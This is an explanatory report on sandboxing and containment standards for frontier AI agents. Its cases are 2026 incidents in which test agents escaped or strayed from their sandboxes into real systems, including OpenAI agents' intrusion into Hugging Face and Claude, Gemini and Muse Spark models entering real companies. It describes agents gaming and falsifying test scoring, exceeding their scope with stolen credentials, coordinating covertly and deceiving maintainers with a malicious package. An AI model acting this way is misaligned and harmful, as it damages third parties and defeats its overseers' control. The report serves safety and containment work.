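# Sandboxing and containment standards for frontier AI models that interact with external systems

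## What is a sandbox, and why would a model inside one touch anyone else's systems?

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what the code running inside it can read, change or contact. Software engineers have long used sandboxes to run programs they do not trust. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, now use them to run code that the models write. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a code runner. These tools act on real computers, which are usually connected to others. Containment is the wider term for everything that keeps a model's effects inside an intended boundary, including the sandbox, network rules, control over login credentials, monitoring and the means of shutting a model down.

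In July 2026, models under test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). Anthropic, a rival developer, then searched its own test records and reported that its Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations, which it did not name (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Hugging Face and these three organisations were third parties, meaning that they did not develop, operate or use the models that entered their systems.

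### The path of one action

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a program that fails a test, and the repair needs a software package that the machine lacks. The model produces only text, which includes a request, in an agreed format, to run an installation command. The harness, which is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and memory, finds and carries out the request. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a design in which the harness sits outside the sandbox and sends commands in. The sandbox runs the command, the output goes back to the model as more text, and the model writes its next step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats this loop as the most basic environment an agent can have. The installation command needs a file from elsewhere, so it sends a request out of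 the sandbox over the network (engineers call such outgoing traffic egress), and someone else's server answers it.

Operators can interrupt this sequence in several places. Training and written instructions make a harmful request less likely, and a cyber classifier, an automated filter for prohibited hacking activity, can block one if it occurs. Such safeguards on the model's behaviour, inputs, outputs and actions are called guardrails. They influence what an agent tends to do but do not limit what it is able to do, a distinction that Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* emphasises. The harness can also withhold a tool, pass the request to a second model for review, or ask a person. Asking a person is a weak safeguard, since users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approved roughly 93% of the requests put to them.

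If the command runs, the sandbox can still block its access to a file or process, and the network boundary can block the outgoing connection. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox blocks a connection to an unlisted site and notifies the user, who can deny it, allow it once or allow it permanently. If a connection gets through, the only remaining defences are the receiving server's own, which the agent's operator can't control.

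A laboratory can also stop the model itself. OpenAI's research systems now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞. The switch is built into the infrastructure that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to add one to an experiment.

Defence in depth means using several independent safeguards, so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. It helps only against actions that pass through the safeguards. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out that a sandbox's protection is incomplete if even one helper tool runs outside it or one channel is unfiltered.

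### Containers, virtual machines, proxies and keys

The kernel is the core part of an operating system that allocates memory, files and network connections to programs. A container is a group of ordinary processes that the kernel isolates so that they can access only the files and processes inside the container. Containers take few resources to create, so an operator can use a fresh one for every run and destroy it afterwards. But all containers on a machine share its kernel, and *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) warns that a single kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape.

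A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. Code that takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the layer that runs the virtual machine on the physical one. Virtual machines used to start slowly and use a lot of memory, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide* describes a commercial service that now boots small ones in under 200 milliseconds. Another option, gVisor, falls between a container and a virtual machine. It places a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the real kernel. An attacker could break out of any of these, but would face a different task in each.

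A sandbox needs separate rules for network traffic. An allowlist permits traffic only to named destinations. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) recommends blocking everything else by default, which protects outside servers from the agent and the agent from dubious downloads. The list works only if traffic cannot bypass it. Docker, a maker of container software, has its sandboxes check ordinary connections against the list, block several other kinds of traffic, and answer DNS queries (the lookups that turn a site's name into a numerical address) through an internal service that applies the same policy. DNS needs this control because an agent can use it to send messages out. In September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training sandbox reached an outside chatbot by sending its questions through DNS, which the network filter did not cover, as *Tracekit Box*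 (2026) notes.

A proxy is a relay that checks each request from the sandbox and forwards the ones that pass. Proxies vary in how much they check. Anthropic says Claude Code's filter restricts which domains a program may contact but does not otherwise inspect the traffic. Anthropic now regards every entry on an allowlist as a grant of capability, because a program allowed to reach a site can use whatever the site offers.

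Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove to a service who is calling. The University of Cambridge reminds its engineers that the machine on which a software team runs an agent often holds many credentials, including keys to live systems. An agent that can read a credential can send it anywhere, so careful designs keep the real one out of reach. With Docker's sandboxes, a proxy on the host machine adds the secret to outgoing requests, so the secret never enters the virtual machine. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes an agent uploading code to GitHub, a code-hosting site. Inside the sandbox, the agent has only a limited credential for talking to the proxy. The proxy verifies that credential, checks that the upload goes to the permitted branch of the project, and only then attaches the token that GitHub accepts.

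### Why an agent needs a way out

A machine with no connections would be easier to contain but useless for many jobs. *Tracekit Box* lists what a programming agent needs for even a small repair: the network, to install packages and call its model; credentials, for the model and often for GitHub; and a way to hand back its work. Each of these can also be used to do harm. An agent can send out data over the network, including any key it can read, and handing back work means changing files that perhaps nobody has reviewed. Agents for office work also need customers' documents and accounts. There is strong pressure to grant more access. Anthropic reports that by 2026 it routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have rejected out of hand a year earlier, and that its developers were more productive as a result.

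Tests have similar needs. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July intrusion, the company's research environment gave each run its own container with a command line, the programming language Python, a browser and a package installer. Some runs were supposed to have no internet access, while others had limited browsing through a centrally controlled web cache. For packages, OpenAI hosted a copy of Artifactory, a JFrog product that fetches software from public registries and stores it. Containers would request packages from Artifactory and never contact the registries directly.

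In its first public account of the incident, OpenAI called the test environment "highly isolated" and said its only network function was package installation. But Artifactory had internet access, which it needed to fetch packages. The agent was "offline" only in the sense that it had no direct internet connection, and it could still communicate with a machine that had one. OpenAI later removed Artifactory from that environment. In October 2026, it announced an end to internet access during frontier training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

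A model may try to get into a third party's systems because its task requires something that seems to be there. The technical report also describes a mundane example from May 2026. An agent in an OpenAI training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. The next day, another agent in the same experiment, this one with web access, needed the same file. It searched public sources without success and reasoned that the exercise probably came from Hugging Face. Nobody had told it to attack anything, but it tried to find the file there using an access token that a user had left exposed on the internet.

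### Laboratory, outside evaluator, released product

The demands on a boundary depend on where the model is running. During training and testing inside a laboratory, the model may be unfinished. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, names sandboxes as the safeguard for this stage, and 日本時事新聞 reports the company's reasons. Models in research have not completed the safety training and review required for release. Research set-ups can also be far larger than public ones, with 10,000 agents used at once on a famous mathematical problem. Finally, training involves huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually. OpenAI therefore relies mainly on isolation and monitoring at this stage, and says that alignment, meaning training a model to behave as its developers intend, cannot yet prevent harm on its own.

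Outside evaluators are institutes and firms that test a model for a laboratory or on their own initiative. OpenAI values them as a guard against self-confirmation, and Anthropic values them for providing more diverse scenarios than it could build alone. UK AISI published its sandboxing tools for this kind of work and has helped its American counterpart, CAISI, and the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research to adopt them. UK AISI's protocol grades isolation separately for the tools a model gets, the host machine it might break into and the network it might reach. Outside testing has its own difficulty, because two organisations share one boundary and each may assume that the other has checked it.

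Released products have their guardrails on, but they work with real accounts and data. What they can reach varies, even among one company's products. Anthropic's chat service runs Claude's code in a temporary container on the company's servers. Claude Code works on the user's own computer, with access to its files, command line and network. Claude Cowork, for office tasks, runs code in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has chosen and its own settings. Laboratory staff also use new models for everyday work before release. At OpenAI, a model at that stage can operate outside the research sandbox and reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so its containment is closer to a released product's than to a test's.

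### Why tests run with the filters off

Many of these cases arose in cybersecurity tests. A common form is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a simulated target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Cyber classifiers are filters meant to block such break-ins. With them on, the test would measure the model and the filter together, and the developer would not learn what the model could do for someone who got past the filter. OpenAI therefore ran ExploitGym, the evaluation behind the July intrusion, without its production classifiers to estimate the model's maximum capability and decide which safeguards it would need for release.

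Developers remove more safeguards in some cases than in others. The Claude models in Anthropic's three incidents lacked the usual classifiers and misuse monitoring but kept their safety training. Developers sometimes go further and use "helpful-only" variants with some guardrails removed. OpenAI gave UK AISI such variants for work on biological misuse.

The sandbox then has to do the work of the missing safeguards while the model is under instructions to attack something. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the harness and instructions of Codex, its commercial programming agent. It found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure outside the exercise could fall to less than one percent of its level under the plainer test instructions. This is the company's own measurement on a single evaluation, not a reliable estimate of a product's failure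 rate, but it suggests that much of the ordinary protection was absent. Anthropic concluded that testing without release safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

### Four kinds of failure

In an escape, a model defeats a working barrier. For example, on 9 July 2026 outbound network controls blocked an OpenAI agent's attempt to reach the internet, which shows that the controls were working. The agent then got out by exploiting weaknesses in Artifactory.

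Claude did not have to escape a sandbox in any of Anthropic's three incidents. It was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, had left a live connection. This kind of mistake is a misconfiguration. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that reached real systems in this way. Stronger virtual machines would have made no difference, but checking the connection before the test began might have helped.

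Sometimes operators grant access on purpose and the agent uses it to go beyond its scope. The scope covers only the systems and actions that the task authorises, even if the agent can reach others. The agent looking for the protein file was allowed to browse the web but not to use a stranger's token. On 26 May, other OpenAI agents with web access went further. They used six exposed tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face and one of those tokens to set up a small relay there. The network worked as configured throughout, and a stricter allowlist would have helped only by removing some of the access that OpenAI had meant to give.

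A released agent can also overstep its authority during ordinary work, even with guardrails on and valid credentials. An early example comes from staff use at OpenAI, which replayed past internal sessions with new monitoring. In one replay, the model found that a computing resource was missing. Without good reason, it logged in to other running machines under its owner's name and tried unsuccessfully to access some that belonged to colleagues. The monitoring missed this, and OpenAI judged it low severity. Containment is of limited use in such a case, because much of what the agent can reach is there for its owner to use.

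These categories describe the state of the barrier, not the model's motives, which matters in awkward cases. The agent that sent questions through DNS was working around a restriction, like the agents that escaped in July. But the filter had never covered DNS, so the failure counts as a path left open.

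## How did OpenAI's models get out of a sealed test and into Hugging Face?

The July 2026 intrusion is unusually well documented. Hugging Face published a short notice on 16 July and a long technical timeline later that month. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day, two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an independent study. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents, including their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The accounts broadly agree on what happened and in what order, but differ on what the agents were trying to achieve.

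### The test and its one connection

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must turn the flaw into a working attack. A successful attack lets the agent read hidden text, called a "flag", which it submits as proof. The instructions allowed agents to use only the specified flaw and said that any other route would count as a failure.

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained this model for persistence and for collaboration between agents. The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its cyber classifiers off.

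The agent and the program it was attacking ran in separate containers. The only link to the outside was Artifactory, the shared package service. Containment depended on Artifactory doing nothing but fetching packages, and on the runs that shared it being unable to contact one another. OpenAI's agents had already broken both conditions before the July test began.

### Precursors, May to early July

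On 8 May, an agent in a training run tried to make Artifactory fetch files it needed from Google Drive, which it could not reach. The attempt failed but left a file in Artifactory's storage. Four days later, the agent that was missing a protein database file deliberately left a note there that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" It needed no exploit because OpenAI had given its agents a shared credential for installing packages, which also let them write where other runs could read. Other agents soon found the notes and added their own.

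By 26 May, agents could make Artifactory relay their requests to outside websites, partly by using tips they had exchanged on this improvised message board. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the service, and within days they were running their own commands on it. OpenAI's responders traced an alert to the same test on 27 June and let the test continue. The agents' traffic brought the service down on 4 July, and the responders then took it offline. They replaced it with a fresh copy, removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the routes they knew about and let cyber tests resume on 7 July.

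According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security. The July repair addressed only security, by erasing the messages and closing known holes. But the research model had been in training while those holes were open, and OpenAI believes this training reinforced the use of improvised channels, which would make agents more likely to look for a new one.

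The precursors also show that it was a mistake not to treat a package service as an exit. Sending every package request through Artifactory made containment depend on Artifactory's own code. The test measured whether models could find unknown flaws in software, so it relied on a large commercial product having no flaws that they could find, and Artifactory had several. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) counted eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI in the release notes for a new version of Artifactory.

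### Out again on 8 July

Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents used the rebuilt service to open a public website. On 9 July, one agent took full control of the virtual machine hosting its container, and a second did the same that night. OpenAI's network controls blocked the second agent, which then escaped through Artifactory using weaknesses that the repair had missed.

Artifactory was a clumsy way to use the internet, and agents had found a better one by then. CyberGym is a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. Somebody had put a CyberGym application online through Modal, a cloud computing company, without requiring a login. On the morning of 9 July, agents took control of the application's container and used it for the rest of the campaign to run programs, send requests and pass on results. They did not breach Modal's own platform; within Modal, they controlled only that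 one customer's container.

Hugging Face had rejected some of the agents' requests as automated traffic because they came from an OpenAI server. Requests sent through Modal did not have this problem. Using Modal may also help explain why Hugging Face could not tell at first whose agents it was dealing with.

### Separate runs, one message board

OpenAI had isolated each run from the others, so each agent should have had only its own abilities and computing budget. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found a new way to leave notes in Artifactory and posted a request for help. The resulting message board quickly overtook an earlier one elsewhere in the service. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents, a small minority of those in the test, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

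The board allowed work to continue after the agent that began it had stopped. The founding agent was running short of budget when another agent with the same task and much more budget arrived, so it handed over its notes. The second agent then gave out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents adopted rules for shared equipment, such as naming an owner, calling a hold or vetoing a plan. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign important messages cryptographically. The system still had problems. In one case, an agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and then went ahead.

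Some agents also ran experiments that could ruin their own chances. One volunteered to try to force its container to restart and said it would report back, but it never posted again, and others warned against repeating the test. Another agreed to sabotage its own target program, then tried to put it off for two hours. The second agent went ahead after a third argued that its score was already lost and that the result could save hundreds of others. An isolated agent could not have learned much from such an experiment, because the agent that ran it usually couldn't use the result.

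Most of this effort went into cheating on the test. Within hours, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. But they concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way, and they spent days trying to get past this check. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks.

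The agents tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, learn how the scorer worked, and falsify their own transcripts. They partly succeeded in the falsification, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, show false output for at least one command. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious trials. The investigators saw no agent succeed in rewriting its past record, but they could not rule it out. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding unless the two accounts refer to different logs or different runs.

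The main consequence for containment is that only one agent had to get lucky. An estimate of what a single agent can do within its budget is a poor guide to a test in which thousands run at once and any of them can publish a working method. Participation also spread quickly. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack on Hugging Face began, more than 90% joined in. About 700 agents took part in total.

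GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, did most of the sorting and counting behind these figures for the investigators, who found several errors in its work. The number of messages is fairly reliable because it comes from a copy of the board, but the number of attackers depends on the model's judgement of what each agent was doing.

### From leaked keys to Hugging Face's servers

The agents first got into Hugging Face with login tokens that users had left exposed in a public dataset on the platform. An agent searching the dataset found them on the morning of 10 July. OpenAI counts 14 tokens, all with permission to upload material, while the investigators mention two working ones. The agent posted what it found to the board, where any other run could use it.

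The rest of the intrusion went quickly:

- **11 July, early morning.** An agent uploaded a dataset built to mislead the Hugging Face servers that process such files. One of them returned its own secret credentials, and these were on the message board within half an hour. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in.
- **11 July, afternoon.** An agent ran its first command on a production server. Others then set up a way to control such servers remotely, passing instructions and results through a public dataset on Hugging Face itself.
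- **Night of 11–12 July.** Agents took over a machine underneath one of the servers and used the keys they found to enter several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. OpenAI puts the time from the first command to administrator-level access at under 13 hours.
- **12–13 July.** Agents used a stolen key to join Hugging Face's private network, which got them past the protection around its source code. They downloaded four private code repositories.

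In all, agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. The controls that failed were ordinary. A system that handled files from untrusted users could be made to run their instructions, and its credentials gave access to much more than its job required.

The attack weakened before Hugging Face ended it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, and by early that morning the eleven most important coordinators were all gone. The investigators suspect that an unidentified outside process killed them. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Some of them mistook the refusals for an outage and decided to wait for the service to recover.

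The incident also involved third parties besides Hugging Face. On 9 July, agents found a login for another company's storage service in a public archive of pasted text. They used the account until 13 July to store credentials and attack tools, though OpenAI found no sign of other harm to the company, which it calls Organization 1. In updates to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) counted four outside accounts on four services in connection with the incident. Agents used one as a relay and one for storage, and only read from the other two. They had also entered a few more accounts during other evaluations.

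An agent with any route to the internet can search for leaked passwords as easily as for anything else, then use them to act under someone else's name without defeating any security controls. OpenAI's agents had done this in May with the exposed Hugging Face tokens. A laboratory would see little reason to account for strangers' passwords when designing a sandbox, because a leaked password normally looks like a problem for its owner or the service that accepts it.

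### How the two companies found each other

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses a language model to separate real threats from routine security alerts. To reconstruct the attack, its staff first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they contained real attack material. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on their own machines. They later accounted for about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

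Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI was still running tests on 19 July, when agents attacked the company's internal systems. They took over a machine that ran Artifactory, obtained administrator control of a cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents running on another internal model used material that earlier agents had left behind to create a new administrator credential for themselves that day. OpenAI says that none of this contributed to the breach of Hugging Face or affected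 its customers' data. But the activity set off the alert that led OpenAI's responders to stop the tests.

On 20 July, those responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the Organization 1 account and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with the intrusion into its systems, and it had seen the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's package service in its logs. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible by trying to warn the victim. OpenAI announced its role publicly on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

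The agents did less confirmed harm than their access would have allowed. According to Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or CyberGym, and read some operational records of search queries. The company found no tampering with public models or published software. But an agent came fairly close on 13 July, when it altered a private code repository and proposed a change that set off an automated process at Hugging Face. The proposal was closed without becoming part of any product. Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and advise its users to change theirs.

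### What the agents were after

OpenAI's first announcement described models "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" that took test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. OpenAI's August report gave the same explanation, that the agents were cheating by looking for the answers online. Hugging Face reached the same conclusion from the logs it had recovered and the five datasets the agents had opened.

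Wijk and colleagues think most agents were looking for something else. They had a model examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. The investigators did not check these labels closely, and the categories overlap, since an agent might want to see an earlier attempt to learn how it was scored.

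The percentages alone don't settle the matter. A better argument for the investigators' view is that many of these agents had already concluded that their task was impossible, and the board already had a method for producing the flags. They therefore had little use for an answer key, but thought they still needed a way to make a flag look honestly earned. OpenAI's account better fits the earlier steps, such as the requests on 8 July for public material about the exercises. It also fits what the agents took, but they could take only what was there, whatever they were looking for. Some agents had no clear plan. The one that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, for example, hoped that old logs might contain something new, and noted that it had plenty of budget left to help the others.

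If the agents were looking for the answers, a laboratory could reduce the risk by keeping benchmark solutions off public platforms. But if they were trying to find out how the scoring worked, any system that might contain relevant information becomes a target, and nobody can list all such systems in advance.

The agents' reasoning shows that they were not confused about their instructions. The investigators found no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of its task, and many in which one noted that it was not. "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," one wrote. Objections rarely changed what happened. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the board for permission to email a private dataset's owner from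 the hijacked Modal container, but gave up the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). Across all the transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

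## What went wrong in tests where the internet was open?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face first had to defeat working controls. In the other test incidents that came to light in the summer of 2026, the models could already reach outside systems, either because a mistake had left them connected or because the testers had let them go online without foreseeing what they would do.

### Claude in exercises that should have been offline

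Irregular, a security firm in Tel Aviv, builds and runs hacking exercises for AI laboratories. A typical job involves thousands of simulated attacks or more and takes 48 to 72 hours, according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Anthropic used Irregular's capture-the-flag exercises to test Claude models before release. The prompts wrongly stated that Claude was offline. They also did not specify which systems were in scope or limit where Claude could look for the flag.

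When Anthropic first reported the problem on 30 July, it knew of three incidents in six runs. In August, its staff found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that the earlier search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe. The total is now four incidents in seven runs, involving four models. The January incident means at least one of these exercises had a live connection about six months before anyone noticed.

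In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target a network address that another machine was using, which cut the target off and made the task impossible. The model recognised this and tried to end the run, but a fault in Anthropic's harness stopped the command from working. It tried to end the run seven more times. It also looked for other routes to the flag, reached the internet and got into a third party's machine, which it mistook for part of the exercise. A password in a file there gave it administrator control. It collected more credentials, changed settings to make access easier and read one person's personal information. The run ended only when the model had used up its budget.

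An internal research model, roughly as capable as Claude Mythos 5, also lost its target, which was set to run for only 24 hours and shut down while the model was still working. The model scanned roughly 9,000 other machines for a replacement. It broke into one company's system, downloaded files and installed a script for controlling the system remotely. Later it recognised the company as real and stopped. Anthropic first wrote that this model had entered several neighbouring systems, but corrected this on 10 September to say that it had tried several and got into one.

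Both models reached the internet through machines inside the exercise that had their own connections. Checking only the agent's own container for internet access would have missed this path. Mythos 5 also found another path, using credentials it came across during its task. Anthropic therefore lists validating every internet path before a test starts as one of the measures that could have helped.

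The Mythos 5 incident was a supply-chain attack, an attack through software that the target trusts. According to a document in the exercise, someone at the fictional company regularly installed a certain software package. No such package existed on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, so Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious one under that name. Anthropic thinks this may have been the intended solution. Publishing it in a closed simulation would have harmed nobody, but on the real PyPI, the code could run on the machine of anyone who installed the package.

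Mythos 5 spent most of the run trying to register an account with PyPI, which required an email address. At one point it tried payment credentials and searched for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. It then found a free email service that PyPI accepted, and published the package. Fifteen real systems ran the package before PyPI removed it less than an hour later. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies, which install new packages in sandboxes to check them for malware. One company's scanner exposed its credentials while running the package, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database. The scanner's sandbox did little to contain the code because the code could obtain credentials that worked outside it. Mythos 5 was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

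The remaining four runs all hit the same real company. Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a person who used a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions on the intended target without success, then searched more widely and found a real company with almost the same name and a website it could reach. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real but continued, generally assuming that the company was part of the exercise.

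Across the four runs, Opus 4.7 took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the most aggressive run, it also downloaded users' email addresses, read chat histories and deleted a user's account. It stopped when the company's server no longer responded. In July, Anthropic considered this the most damaging of the three incidents it then knew about.

Besides having an open connection, the models in these cases had all run into trouble with their targets. Opus 4.6 and the research model had lost theirs, and Opus 4.7 had failed for hours to get what it needed from its own. All the runs were also long, with about 10 to 34 hours of active work. An exercise can therefore work as designed for the first few hours and become dangerous later, and a short trial run would probably not reveal the problem.

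### One fault, several laboratories

Irregular's account focuses on the exercise whose fictional name matched a real domain. The exercise simulated a malicious employee at a medium-sized company who wants data from a production database, and the model had to begin by gathering information about the company. Irregular says it normally checks that its fictional names do not belong to anyone, but in this case the check missed a little-known domain. Such a check can also go out of date, because somebody can register a matching domain after the exercise is built.

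Irregular and Anthropic describe the instructions differently. Irregular says the model was given the internal network addresses where it should find its target and was not told to attack anything outside. Anthropic says its prompts set no limits on where to look. Both accounts can be true, because giving a model an address to start from does not forbid it to go elsewhere when it fails there. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of which systems were in and out of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

 

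Irregular's misunderstanding with Anthropic was apparently part of a wider problem. A source told Axios that Irregular and the AI labs had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026).

Other laboratories had also used Irregular's exercises. OpenAI (2026) learned of its case on 29 July and described it a week later in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*. Its models were also told that they had no internet access, and the fictional target's name again matched a real domain. A model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found and used credentials to operate it. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still under way.

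Meta has published less. It confirmed that an evaluator's misconfiguration gave its model Muse Spark 1.1 internet access, and that the model exploited a weakness at a company Meta did not name. The Information reported that the model had also altered the company's internal environment. Meta had not confirmed this when the legal-technology outlet ComplexDiscovery reviewed the cases in August. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* also quotes Irregular as saying that the Meta case arose from the issue Anthropic had disclosed.

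Google's cases date from May but became public only in September, when the Wall Street Journal reported and Google confirmed them. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that her team had contacted the affected parties and worked with its partner on changes to the tests. The explanation comes mainly from Irregular, which told the Journal that Google's model, Gemini, was not supposed to have internet access, and told Axios that the same security issues had caused the other laboratories' incidents. Here, too, a fictional company shared its name with a real one.

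Gemini got into the systems of three companies. In one case it guessed passwords until one worked, as *Google Gemini accessed protected systems of 3 real companies* (Sinkewicz, 2026) also reports. In the other two it used credentials from a public repository. Sabin writes that it stopped after identifying the companies as real, and *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that it took no information. A single matching name would not explain all three intrusions. Irregular describes a model that strayed to a site with a somewhat similar name and found publicly posted credentials. This may have been one of Google's cases, but Irregular does not identify the laboratory.

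Irregular says that all the later disclosures refer to the issue that Anthropic made public on 30 July, and the other companies' accounts fit this. It also traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, which is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's account. The name clash affected one scenario, but Anthropic describes four challenges, and Claude reached the internet from all of them. The fault they shared was the open connection, and the name clash only gave some models an obvious place to go.

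One naming mistake led models from several of Irregular's customers to attack the same company's domain, and they broke in repeatedly. Adding up the laboratories' victims would therefore probably count some companies more than once. Opus 4.7 found accounts on the domain that looked like the work of earlier players, and Anthropic suspects that other AI instances had created them.

Irregular puts the frequency at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's original figures, six runs out of 141,006, come to about one in 23,500. Laboratories run so many tests that even these low rates matter. At Anthropic's rate, a laboratory that ran 100,000 similar tests should expect about four break-ins. That rate is an average, and the risk was presumably much higher in a long run with a dead target and an open connection.

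Irregular concludes that the incident shows nothing notable about any model's capabilities or behaviour. This is reasonable for capabilities, since the real domain lacked several common protections and most frontier models could have broken in. It is less convincing for behaviour, because Gemini reportedly stopped when it recognised real companies, whereas Opus 4.7 did not, and Anthropic has since withdrawn its early view that the incidents were mainly operational failures.

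### When the institute left the internet on

UK AISI deliberately gave its agents access to the open internet so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It was comparing a new cyber range, a simulated network for hacking exercises, with an existing one, and ran seven models on them a total of 122 times. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems, and the developers' cyber classifiers were off.

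According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions without the institute's approval in 10 of the runs between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models had no recorded violations in their 44 combined runs.

The figure for Mythos 5 is thousands of times higher than the rate in Anthropic's review, but the two are not comparable. UK AISI's agents had open internet access by design and a very hard task, and their runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

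That agent attempted a supply-chain attack on a public open-source project. According to the institute's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), the agent found the project by searching GitHub and apparently mistook it for part of the task. It proposed a malicious change to the code, invented people to vouch for the change, and sent messages and files to the project's maintainers, the people who decide what goes into it. It also planted hidden instructions for other AI coding tools. When someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the agent's statements that the maintainer was simulated often rested on invalid reasoning.

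A human maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious ran the code in an isolated environment, which the agent briefly accessed. *Deviant Machines* (2026) credits these two people with preventing harm, and UK AISI has found no evidence of any. The institute also acknowledges that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant. None of the institute's own technical controls kept the agent from reaching the maintainer.

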